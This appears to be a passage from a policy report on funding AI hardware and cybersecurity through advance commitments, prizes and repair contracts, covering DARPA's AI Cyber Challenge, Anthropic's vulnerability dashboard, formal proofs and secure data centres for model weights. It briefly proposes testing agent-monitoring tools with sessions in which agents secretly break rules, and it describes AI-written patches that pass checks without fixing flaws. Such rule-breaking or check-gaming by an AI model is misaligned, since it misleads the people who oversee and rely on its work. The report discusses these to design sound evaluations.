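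The government could cause a delay itself. In July 2026 it was still looking for an organisation to host the computer, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Expression of Interest* (2026). The site needs up to 10 megawatts of power by early 2028. If the site isn't ready, a company could have working chips and nowhere to install them, so the contracts should specify whether the company still gets paid.

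### The Scaling Inference Lab

The Scaling Inference Lab could test the chips. ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research, set up the lab, and an organisation called CommonAI runs it. ARIA had already invested £50 million in this area, and the hardware plan adds at least £20 million for the lab. The lab's staff help companies build new chips into complete systems and measure how well they perform on realistic work. Through the lab, the British company Oriole Networks is working with the American chipmaker AMD on a system that uses light to move data between chips.

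The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wants the government's Sovereign AI fund to work with the lab to validate new hardware and prepare it for AIRR, but the department has not given the lab a stated role in deciding whether Fractile, OLIX and Lumai have met their contracts. The lab would have the right equipment and skills for this. But it also exists to help companies win investors and customers, so failing one of them would be awkward. The lab could run the tests and leave the verdict to an independent committee, like the one that judged pneumococcal vaccines.

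The lab is push funding, but it can make pull funding cheaper by showing developers early on that a design won't work. The developer in the earlier example faced $40 million of research with a 20% chance of success, so it needed a payment of $200 million above production costs. Suppose the sponsor provided a test that, after the first $10 million of spending, would identify half of the designs that are going to fail. The developer would then spend the other $30 million only 60% of the time. Its average research cost would fall to $28 million, and the sponsor could promise $140 million instead of $200 million.

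### Performance without a security requirement

Neither the plan nor the announcements set a security requirement for the chips. The department says in general terms that public buyers can set expectations for security, but it funds hardware security separately, through an £18 million research programme. It also promotes CHERI, a British processor technology that blocks whole classes of software attack. The security certifications listed in the *Expression of Interest* apply to the host site. A host that lacks them needs only a credible plan to obtain them by December 2028, most of a year after the first chips are due to start running.

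The contracts may contain confidential security clauses, but the government's stated aims are performance and industrial growth. Its December announcement opens with the 450 jobs it expects the purchase to create. Fractile's founder, Walter Goodwin, hopes the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, will use the new computer. That would be useful, but cheaper inference helps everyone who runs AI models, including attackers.

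The purchase is therefore better evidence about whether a government can buy novel AI hardware through an advance commitment than about whether it can buy protection that way. Britain has shown that it can attract credible suppliers and award contracts in just over a year, but it has not yet had to judge a finished chip.

A security condition might have been fairly cheap to add, because these companies are still developing their products and design changes cost less before manufacturing begins. But it could also have driven away a bidder or delayed the computer. The government will face the same choice when it spends the next £250 million.

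### Well-funded winners

The November 2025 announcement was meant for start-ups that struggled to get going without investment, but two of the three winners did not fit that description well by the time they won. Fractile raised £165 million in May 2026 and more than £500 million in November, three and a half weeks before the award, at a valuation above £5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). OLIX was part of a fundraising round of at least £100 million in August and was already worth over $1 billion. If the three companies split the contracts equally, each would receive about £49 million, less than a tenth of what Fractile raised in November.

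Fractile and OLIX would almost certainly have developed their chips without this order, but it may still have sped up their work or persuaded them to do more of it in Britain. Investors had known about the commitment for a year when they invested in Fractile, and some may have done so partly because they expected the company to win the order. The same uncertainty applies to GSK's and Pfizer's investments in vaccine production. The order may have been most likely to make a difference to Lumai, since the government mentions no comparable investment in it.

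Comparing the winners with the companies that narrowly lost could help show the commitment's effect. If the losing companies found other customers and delivered chips just as quickly, the commitment probably made little difference. Three winners are too few for a reliable comparison, but the government could at least publish the number of bidders and their scores.

The state also owns shares in both Fractile and OLIX. Its Sovereign AI fund invested in OLIX in August and in Fractile in November, when the state-owned British Business Bank invested in Fractile too. Ministers present the investments and the purchase as a single effort to help these companies grow.

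Owning shares does little to protect taxpayers from a bad deal. If the state owned 2% of a company and paid it £10 million too much, its shares would gain about £200,000 in value, and taxpayers would still lose £9.8 million. The bigger worry is that officials may be tempted to accept a disappointing chip, because a failed test would embarrass the ministers who chose the company and could lower the value of the state's shares. An independent judge and a published benchmark would make it harder to accept a poor chip.

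### The case for a first customer

The government's main argument is that real use shows whether a product works well. Customers in a market dominated by large suppliers are reluctant to depend on an unknown chip, so a start-up can build a working prototype and still have no sales. Many researchers would run their own work on the new hardware in AIRR. If it performed well, larger customers could buy it with more confidence. The department expects most of the economic value to come from those later sales, and estimates that 5% of the world market for AI chips would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue.

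This argument differs from the one for vaccine AMCs, which was mainly about hold-up. Hold-up is less of a risk for Fractile, because it could sell its chips to cloud companies instead. The first buyer takes the risk of finding out whether the chip works, and every later buyer benefits from that information. Private companies have little reason to take that risk on behalf of their competitors, so there is a reasonable case for the government to take it. But the case depends on the government publishing how the chips perform, including when they perform badly.

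The size of the order matters less on this view. Microsoft would spend the order's £146.8 million in about ten hours at the rate it spent on AI infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. An order that small can't sustain a chip company for long, but it may be big enough for a convincing test.

In its coverage of the June plan, Raconteur pointed out that ministers wanted British chips in the new computer but did not guarantee that the money would go to British companies. The first £146.8 million, awarded in December, went to three British companies. That raises the opposite concern, that officials might pass over a better foreign chip, and without the scores outsiders can't tell whether they did.

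Participants at an industry event warned that the government lacks the technical depth to choose between hardware designs, according to the trade association techUK (2026). A true AMC, open to any chip that passed the benchmark, would avoid that choice. Britain instead chose three companies before their chips had entered service, so officials had to judge which designs were likely to work. Frontier uses outside reviewers for similar judgements, but the British government has not announced who advised it.

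### Paying companies to solve set problems

Britain also has a second purchasing programme that, unlike the chip commitment, includes security. The Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme opened on 31 August 2026 with up to £100 million for small British companies, according to Sovereign AI's *Procurement*. The government sets a problem, companies propose solutions, and the winners receive contracts to develop and test their solutions while keeping the intellectual property. The scheme is for technology that is past early research but still needs testing and customers, according to Business Quarter's *UK opens £100m AI procurement drive* (2026).

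The first four problems were raising productivity in the health service, using AI in military operations, getting more out of public computers, and making AI agents safe to adopt. Wraight (2026) reported in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* that the budget had grown to £180 million by December. The first two contracts totalled £5.1 million, less than 3% of the budget. Arondite received £3.1 million to help the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers. Doubleword received £2 million for an 18-month project to run AI models on British computers, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of output.

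Doubleword's target is easy to measure, so the government could have made part of the payment depend on it. The government would have needed to choose the starting point carefully, because earlier in 2026 the company used software alone to triple the efficiency of inference on Isambard-AI, one of Britain's public supercomputers. If computing costs fell in proportion, that improvement would already have cut them by two thirds, so the target is demanding only if the government measures from the improved system. Software improvements also pose a problem for the chip contracts, since a new chip that does twice as much work as a GPU would fall behind if better software tripled what the GPU could do.

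The problem about AI agents is the closest either programme comes to defensive AI technology. Sovereign AI wants a method, preferably automated, that helps an organisation's head of security judge the risks of a particular agent in a particular setting. Companies can also propose ways to reduce those risks through monitoring and controls. Neither of the first two contracts was for this problem. A second round of the competition was due to open on 7 December.

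A development contract suits this problem better than an AMC because there is no standard test for whether an agent is safe to use. Sovereign AI also prefers solutions that many organisations can adopt, such as those built on open-source software. These tools earn their makers little, so the government's payment matters more here than for Fractile's chips.

Monitoring tools would be the easiest part to support with pull funding. Testers could record thousands of sessions in which agents do ordinary office work, and secretly make the agents break a rule in some of them. The government would pay according to how many violations a tool caught and how few false alarms it raised. As with planted signals in wastewater, the testers would have to keep changing the violations so companies couldn't tailor their tools to them.

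## The AI Cyber Challenge and payments for repairing software

The US government has already paid for a defensive AI product and tested it. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon agency behind the driverless vehicle contest, ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, a government health research agency. They offered prizes for AI systems that could find and repair security flaws in software without human help.

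### How the contest worked

Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final. DARPA awarded each of them $2 million after the semifinal in August 2024, which rewarded a tested result and funded another year of work (DARPA, 2024). The top three finalists then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Prizes for the two rounds totaled $22.5 million.

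The final used 24 real open-source projects, including curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers scored teams on 63 flaws, most of which they had planted. Each team received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models, and its system had to run by itself for about 143 hours. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the contest from its database and the finalists' code. Several of them had helped organise the contest or had competed in it, some on the winning team.

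Teams could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | Points | What it had to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | An input that makes the program crash or misbehave |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | A change that removes the flaw and keeps the program working |
| Assessment | 0.5 to 1 | A correct verdict on another tool's warning about a possible flaw |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | A correct match between the proof, patch or warning for the same flaw |

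The organisers set these values according to how much work each submission would save a developer, or waste if it was wrong. A patch submitted at the last minute earned half as much as an immediate one. Teams also lost points for inaccuracy. If *r* is the share of a team's submissions on a challenge that were correct, the penalties that Zhang and colleagues report fit a multiplier of

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

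A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. The rule left room for experiments but penalized indiscriminate guessing heavily. Before penalties, the American and South Korean team Theori was in second place with 227 points, against 220 for the New York company Trail of Bits. Theori's penalties dropped it to third, which cost it $1.5 million. Trail of Bits (2025) also believed that the penalties decided second place.

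Planting the flaws made scoring more objective because the organisers knew what was wrong with each program. They could run the patched program on an input that had triggered the flaw to see whether it still crashed, then run the project's ordinary tests to see whether everything else still worked. In the semifinal, a team could earn points for a patch only if it had also proved that the flaw existed, which disadvantaged systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. In the final, the organisers dropped that condition and tested each patch against the proofs from all the teams. Running the contest in stages let them correct the specification before they awarded the largest prizes.

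Automatic tests still let bad patches through. Zhang and colleagues later gave the same flaws to two simpler AI tools, one of them the general coding agent Claude Code. Experts examined the patches that passed every automatic check and rejected 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the other tool's. Some patches stopped a crash without removing its cause, for example by limiting how many times an endless loop could run. One patch prevented a crash in an image library but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges. The two highest-placed systems in the contest did better, but 16% and 21% of their patches were wrong.

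### Results and release

The finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 68%. In the semifinal, teams had patched 25%. Patches took 45 minutes on average. The administrators first announced a total of 70 planted flaws and later corrected it to 63. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

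DARPA gave the average cost as $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful proof, patch, assessment or bundle, and puts the teams' total spending on computing and AI models at $359,000. Dividing that total by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 per flaw. One good system would spend less, because several teams often repaired the same flaw, but the cost per flaw is closer to what a buyer of repairs would want to know.

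The final rewarded reliability at least as much as technical skill. Zhang and colleagues found that fuzzing, an established method that feeds a program many semi-random inputs, could find 34 of the 63 flaws, and that a simple AI agent could patch 31. A system that did both without breaking down would have finished in the top three. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin partly because its rivals' systems failed. Wireshark alone needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of them. A research grant might have rewarded those teams for their clever methods, but the prize was right to reward reliability, because a tool that has to protect software unattended is of little use if it stops on the second day.

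All seven finalists had to publish their systems as open-source software, according to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025). This condition made the prize more important to the teams, because a product that anyone can copy is hard to sell. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for finalists that built their technology into software used in critical infrastructure.

That was only about 6% of the prize money, and adoption was the weaker part of the programme. According to Zhang and colleagues, the systems ran on large groups of cloud computers with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, whereas a volunteer who maintains a free library needs something cheap that runs on one machine. Projects would also have to fit the systems into their own testing and code review. The teams had built their systems to score well, and the scoring rule gave no points for ease of adoption. A sponsor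 could have held back part of the grand prize until, say, 50 projects were using the winning system.

### General models catch up

In April 2026, eight months after the final, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its model Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws. By May, Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) reported on its public dashboard that by 2 November its Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had confirmed 6,009. The finalists in DARPA's contest had spent two years building systems that found 54 flaws in the scored set and 25 others.

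The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic searched far more software for much longer, but it shows how quickly a target can become outdated. A sponsor who announced the same contest today would be paying for something companies already do with general models, so the prize would have little additionality. Zhang and colleagues think some of the finalists' work will last, because language models still produce false information and work better alongside older techniques such as fuzzing. They also expect stronger models to make the next generation of systems simpler.

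Repair is less outdated than discovery as a funding target. One capable system can find a flaw, but fixing it in an open-source project also requires a maintainer to understand the report, accept the change and publish a new version.

### Bug bounties under strain

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw in a company's or project's software. According to DARPA, payments range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. Bounties are a simple form of pull funding, since the sponsor pays only after confirming the flaw and doesn't need to choose researchers in advance.

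But the sponsor has to read every report, including the worthless ones. This was tolerable when a plausible report took hours of skilled work to write. Suppose a bounty pays $500 for each real flaw, and 2% of an AI tool's reports describe one. Each report earns $10 on average, so if it costs $1 to generate, the sender profits by submitting as many as possible. The maintainers have to read 50 reports, on average, to find one flaw. If each takes an hour, the project spends 50 hours and $500 to learn about one flaw, which it still has to repair.

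The maintainers of curl ended their bounty in January 2026 after receiving many poor AI-written reports, but the volume of reports remained a problem. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made in public, citing an "avalanche" of reports, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones, and nine still awaited a decision.

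Requiring a deposit would discourage careless reports. If the sender in the example had to put down $10 per report, refunded only if the report was valid, it would lose an average of $9.80 in deposits per report and no longer make a profit. A careful researcher who is right 80% of the time would lose an average of only $2 per report and still expect $400 in bounties. But even a small deposit may deter newcomers and people who would otherwise report a flaw as a favour.

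### The gap between finding and fixing

A deposit would filter the reports, but a bounty would still pay for discovery, and Anthropic's dashboard shows how far repair has fallen behind:

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Outside security firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
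| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Anthropic skipped the outside check for 3,225 of the 5,087 reports and sent them directly to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. It has also not yet had the capacity to report some confirmed flaws.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that the security company VulnCheck had counted fewer repairs, with 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that maintainers had received but not fixed. Cornelißen explains that VulnCheck counted the entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never replied. The share of reported flaws with a fix is therefore about 4% by VulnCheck's count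 and 12% by the other.

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculated that between September and November Anthropic's total of possible flaws rose by 11,813, while the number marked as fixed in the ledger rose by only 15. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and it chose the less favourable count. By Anthropic's broader count, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws in May (quoted in Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). The share with a fix has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without one has grown from about 1,500 to 4,500.

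Maintainers are the main constraint on repairs. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported that some had asked Anthropic to slow down, and that a serious flaw took about two weeks to fix on average. Paying for more discoveries would lengthen maintainers' queue and create a list of unrepaired flaws that would be very valuable to an attacker who stole it.

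The ledger also shows how much payments would depend on the definition of a flaw. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. A sponsor that had agreed to pay for confirmed flaws would have to pay for both. Severity ratings are no safer a basis for payment. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

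### Buying a mathematical proof

Formal verification is a kind of security work that avoids most arguments about whether the supplier has delivered. Someone writes a precise property, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", and then a proof that the program has it. A fairly small program called a proof checker checks every step. If it accepts the proof, the property holds under the stated assumptions, so the buyer does not have to understand the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

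This makes proofs unusually simple to buy. The Pentagon's contest needed planted flaws, hidden tests and experts to decide whether a patch was good. A buyer of proofs can publish the property to be proved and the checker in advance, and any supplier can run the same check before submitting. The buyer can't interpret the specification more strictly after the supplier has spent its money, which removes one form of hold-up. A proof is equally good whether a professor, a start-up or an AI model wrote it, so the sponsor can make an open offer instead of choosing suppliers.

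Until recently, few people could have taken up such an offer, because verification required years of expert work. That changed in October with Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with the verification company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes free software and also supplied the programs for DARPA's final. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, indicates the scale.

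The project started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass inputs to a library and check whether it crashes. Even after billions of runs, a fuzz test has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Claude turned each of 239 tests into a formal statement that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, and then proved it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

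Some of the statements were false at first because the libraries contained flaws. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reported that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and wrote repairs for them. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text. A sponsor who pays for a proof therefore also pays for the repairs needed to make the property true, and does not have to count or rate the flaws.

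Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate such proofs, security may no longer depend on patching each new flaw quickly. Galois specialises in formal verification, so it has an interest in this view, but the October results support it for the kinds of error the proofs cover.

### A perfect proof of the wrong property

A proof can pass the proof checker even if the property it proves is not worth having. For example, a supplier could earn a reward for proving that a library never crashes by making it reject every input, which would also make it useless. The buyer would have to require that the library also pass its original tests.

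The October proofs cover less than "no crashes" suggests. They cover only the parts of each library that the fuzz tests reach, and only when the code is compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers use, and run in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. Compiling the same source code for an ordinary server produces different machine instructions, which the proofs do not cover. A buyer who cares about hospital servers should name those servers' processors in the specification.

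Many dangerous flaws never cause a crash. A login page that accepts any password, for example, still runs normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these logic bugs, which break unwritten rules about how software should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Serious examples in Anthropic's ledger include a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity, and one in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let outsiders gain an administrator's powers. A proof that the software never crashes would not have ruled out either flaw.

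Proofs can establish stronger properties when the software has a written standard. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Most software has no such standard, so somebody would first have to write one. Writing a standard suits a grant, because its quality is a matter of judgement.

Mistakes can also enter through the definitions a proof relies on. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, engineers used Claude to verify the mathematics in one of the company's research papers. An error in the part that everyone had to take on trust made one theorem weaker than the paper claimed. Claude proved the stronger version anyway, but the engineers found most of the problems only after building a tool for reviewing the statements.

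A supplier paid for each proof would have less reason to point out that the sponsor's specification asked for too little. Before publishing its offer, a sponsor could therefore hire a red team, testers who attack a product to find its weaknesses, to try to write a program that meets the specification but is plainly insecure. Each time they succeeded, the sponsor would add to the specification and ask them to try again.

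### A contract for repairs that last

For flaws that no available proof covers, a sponsor could pay for repairs that maintainers accept and that still work months later. Suppose it publishes a list of important open-source projects and offers suppliers $2,000 per repair: $500 when the maintainers release the patch, and $1,500 if the flaw is still gone six months later. The supplier pays a $500 deposit with each patch. If the maintainers reject the patch, they keep the deposit as payment for their time. If they accept it, the supplier gets the deposit back and the sponsor pays the maintainers $500, so the maintainers have no financial reason to prefer either answer.

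The table compares a supplier that checks its work with one that submits whatever an AI model produces. The costs and success rates are invented, though two of the seven finalists in DARPA's contest had patch accuracy of about 30% or less.

| Per patch submitted | Careful supplier | Careless supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing and checking it | $800 | $100 |
| Chance that maintainers accept it | 80% | 30% |
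| Chance that an accepted patch lasts six months | 95% | 60% |
| Average payment | $1,540 | $420 |
| Average deposit lost | $100 | $350 |
| Average profit | $640 | −$30 |

Without the deposit and the delay, the careless supplier would earn $500 per patch while spending $100, and could afford to submit large numbers of patches to every project on the list.

At these prices, it would cost about $11 million to repair the roughly 4,500 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that have been reported to maintainers but not fixed. That is half of what DARPA and ARPA-H spent on prizes for the two rounds. The figure would be lower in practice, because some of the reports are wrong. Money might not be enough, though, since a volunteer with a full-time job may not want to review 50 patches at any price. The sponsor could let projects appoint paid reviewers, or start with the projects that ask to join.

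Some evidence suggests that careful work gets repairs accepted. Cornelißen runs a project that uses AI to search open-source software, checks each finding and sends maintainers evidence they can reproduce. He reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of the project's 120 findings. That rate is several times higher than Anthropic's, though the project is tiny and the figures are his own.

The contract would need rules against several kinds of cheating:

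- Someone could quietly add a flaw to a project and then collect the reward for repairing it. The sponsor should pay only for flaws that were in the software before it announced the scheme, or at least a year before the repair.
- A supplier could split one repair into several. DARPA's organisers planted five nearly identical flaws in one function of a program called shadowsocks, and some systems repaired all five with a single patch. The sponsor should pay by underlying cause, so that nobody earns more by submitting five patches.
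- A patch could block the known attack and leave the weakness open. Before the second payment, a red team should try variations of the original attack. This test should decide the payment, and not whether the same lines of code are still there, because maintainers often rewrite code for other reasons.

A released patch protects only the people who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic cautions that its count of patches doesn't show how many users have installed them. The supplier can't control whether users install a patch, so it would be unfair to make its payment depend on that. The sponsor could instead pay software distributors to deliver important patches quickly.

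Two proposals in IFP's *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of AI projects, have similar aims. One of them, Operation Patchlight, would use advanced AI to give cyber defenders an advantage, and payments for lasting repairs would be one way to fund that work. As AI improves, these payments would hold their value better than a prize for building a repair system, because repairs made with any tool would qualify, although the sponsor would have to lower the price as repairs became cheaper. IFP has since recommended that several American agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, invest more in the country's resilience to cyberattacks. Either of these two agencies could buy the repairs.

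The Great Refactor would use large-scale automation to protect critical open-source code against memory errors, for example by rewriting old code in a language such as Rust, which prevents most of them. Paying for each repair would suit rewrites poorly, because a rewrite may remove hundreds of flaws that nobody has found, and paying by the line would reward long programs. It would be better to pay for each whole library that has a proof of memory safety, passes its original tests and has replaced the old version in the main Linux distributions.

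The sponsor should require only that a library have no memory errors, so that suppliers can either rewrite it in another language or prove the existing code safe, whichever is cheaper. When IFP published the proposal in August 2025, such proofs still seemed impractical for most projects, but 14 months later Claude had proved a limited form of safety for 123 libraries without rewriting them.

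## Secure chips and data centres

Repairing software does not protect an AI model from someone who can open the chip it runs on or bribe a technician. The most valuable target is the model's weights, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The chips are also at risk, mainly from smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smuggling has probably been extensive enough to undermine the restrictions significantly, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security.

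A developer will pay for some protection because it wants to keep its model weights secret. But a chipmaker has already been paid by the time a customer passes a chip to a smuggler, and hardly anyone except governments has a reason to pay for protection against smuggling.

### Why companies buy too little protection

Even for weights, companies may buy less security than the public would want. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 security experts, points out that a company bears only part of the harm from a breach, because a breach can also harm national security and the company's competitors.

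Suppose a theft would cost a company $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and that $150 million of extra security would cut the chance of theft by five percentage points. The company would save only $50 million on average, so it wouldn't buy the security. The average saving for everyone, including the company, would be $550 million. If a sponsor paid a little over $100 million of the bill, the company would gain by paying the rest.

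Security can also slow research, and a company may fear that its rivals won't accept the same delay. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Government agencies or industry groups set up each regime because they believed that the market alone would not produce enough protection.

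### Five security levels

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND defined five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
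| SL3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agency, standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

IFP says that no commercial AI data centre is close to SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, without a special effort, AI companies will automate much of their research before they reach SL5.

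RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility for running finished models. The design divides the system into isolated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. IFP reports RAND's cost estimates as $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million at enterprise scale. These figures cover the whole data centre. A buyer that needed the computing anyway would want help only with the extra cost of security, which IFP does not list separately.

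RAND thinks builders could start now with proven technology, and is highly confident that the design would protect weights for five years. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) seem less sure that the hardware is ready. In their preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, they note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and that chipmakers do not promise protection against physical attack.

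Much of this disagreement arises because the facilities have different purposes. RAND's facility has fixed software, few connections and strict limits on who can enter, so the building can make up for some of the chips' weaknesses. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect training and research, which involve more people and frequent code changes. A sponsor should probably start with a facility for running models, because it is easier to specify and can be built before new chips are available.

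### Who could promise to buy

A government is the most obvious buyer. It has its own secrets to process, and it already employs people who certify secure buildings and people who break into them. IFP wants the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others to build a prototype at SL4 or SL5, perhaps with hardware donated by AI companies, chipmakers or cloud providers. Donations would reduce the cost, but the design would have to fit the donated chips. The facility would protect a company's model weights only if the company moved them there, which IFP envisages happening in an emergency.

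A government can also create demand by refusing to buy AI services from companies with poor security. Mitch and colleagues consider such a scheme and warn that it would reach only companies that want government business. If the requirements were too strict, some of those companies might give up on government sales.

A group of AI companies could make a joint commitment, as Frontier's members did for carbon removal. The contract could be written to take effect only once five companies had signed, so that each would know its rivals were paying too. If each of the five promised $60 million, the fund would total $300 million. It should pay for a tested design that every member could build for itself, because competitors are unlikely to keep their model weights in the same building. Some of this cooperation already exists, since security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft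 SL5 standard, but their contributions do not commit either company to buy anything.

The third candidate is a cloud provider. Even the top estimate of $345 million is less than 1% of what Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. Cloud providers also buy enough chips to influence their design, if they ask early. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features take years to develop and that a buyer can't influence a chip after its maker has settled the design.

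A cloud provider will build secure data centres only if it expects customers to pay more for them. A government may therefore do best to promise to rent a set amount of computing from any provider whose data centre passes the tests. The provider could rent the rest to AI companies. Having other customers would protect it from hold-up, and the government would not have to pay for the whole building.

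### A specification with tests

When IAPS wrote its report, no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. But the draft SL5 standard appeared in March 2026, and in July NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance on AI data centre security. A NIST (2026) workshop agenda lists talks on the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3.

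A contract for a secure data centre could combine existing certificates with new tests. The first two rows of this table and the idea of limiting outgoing data come from the draft SL5 standard.

| Requirement | Test | Available today? |
|---|---|---|
| Building follows ICD 705, the American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence | Inspection by an accrediting official | Yes, but the rules need adapting to AI data centres |
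| Two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, on every link between sites | Laboratory certification under FIPS 140-3, a US standard for encryption equipment | Yes |
| Hardware limit on how fast data can leave | Inspect the hardware and try to exceed the limit | Easy to measure, but no agreed limit |
| Chip protects weights even if an attacker controls the host computer | Give testers control of the host | Testers could do this, but current chips might fail |
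| Opening a chip or its enclosure destroys the keys or leaves visible damage | Attack samples with drills, probes and lasers | For bank cards and encryption devices; no established test for AI chips |
| Whole facility withstands a six-month attack | Red team tries to remove a planted file | Yes, but not at SL5 strength |

The limit on outgoing data works because model weights are large. A link that carries ten gigabits a second could move two terabytes of weights out of the building in 27 minutes. At one megabit a second, the same theft would take about six months, yet the link could still carry around 20,000 words of answers every second. The limit does not stop a thief from stealing a short research idea or training a copy on the model's answers. It would also make training one model across several sites hard, because Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff carry larger transfers between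 buildings on encrypted drives.

The red team's budget is a bigger problem. An SL4 attack costs up to $10 million, or about 3% of the price of an enterprise-scale facility, so a buyer could afford to stage one as a test. An SL5 attack could cost $1 billion, around three times as much as the facility. The buyer would have to give its testers a head start, such as the floor plans, the source code, a technician's badge and control of one computer inside. A $10 million attack could then begin from a position that a real attacker might need years to reach. Such a test would show whether the inner defences hold when the outer ones fail, but it couldn't prove that the facility had reached SL5.

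The supplier has to build the data centre before it faces this test. Suppose a proof of concept costs $50 million and has a 50% chance of passing. If a failure ended the contract, the buyer would have to promise $100 million. If the supplier could instead spend $5 million on repairs after a failure and try again, with an 80% chance of passing the second time, its overall chance would rise to 90% and its average cost to $52.5 million, so a payment of about $58 million would be enough. The buyer should use a different red team for the second attempt, so that the supplier can't pass by fixing only the holes the first team found.

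Some of the missing pieces suit push funding better. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Staff vetting, for example, is hard to fund by paying for results. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help, and a supplier can't remove that need by working harder.

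### Export permission as payment

A government can also reward companies with access to export markets instead of money. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommended that the US Commerce Department encourage research on chip security through "advance export market commitments", and cited vaccine AMCs as the model. The department would promise chipmakers better access to foreign markets if they built specified security features into their products. For example, it could agree not to extend export controls to new countries, or make it easier to sell to lower-risk customers in China.

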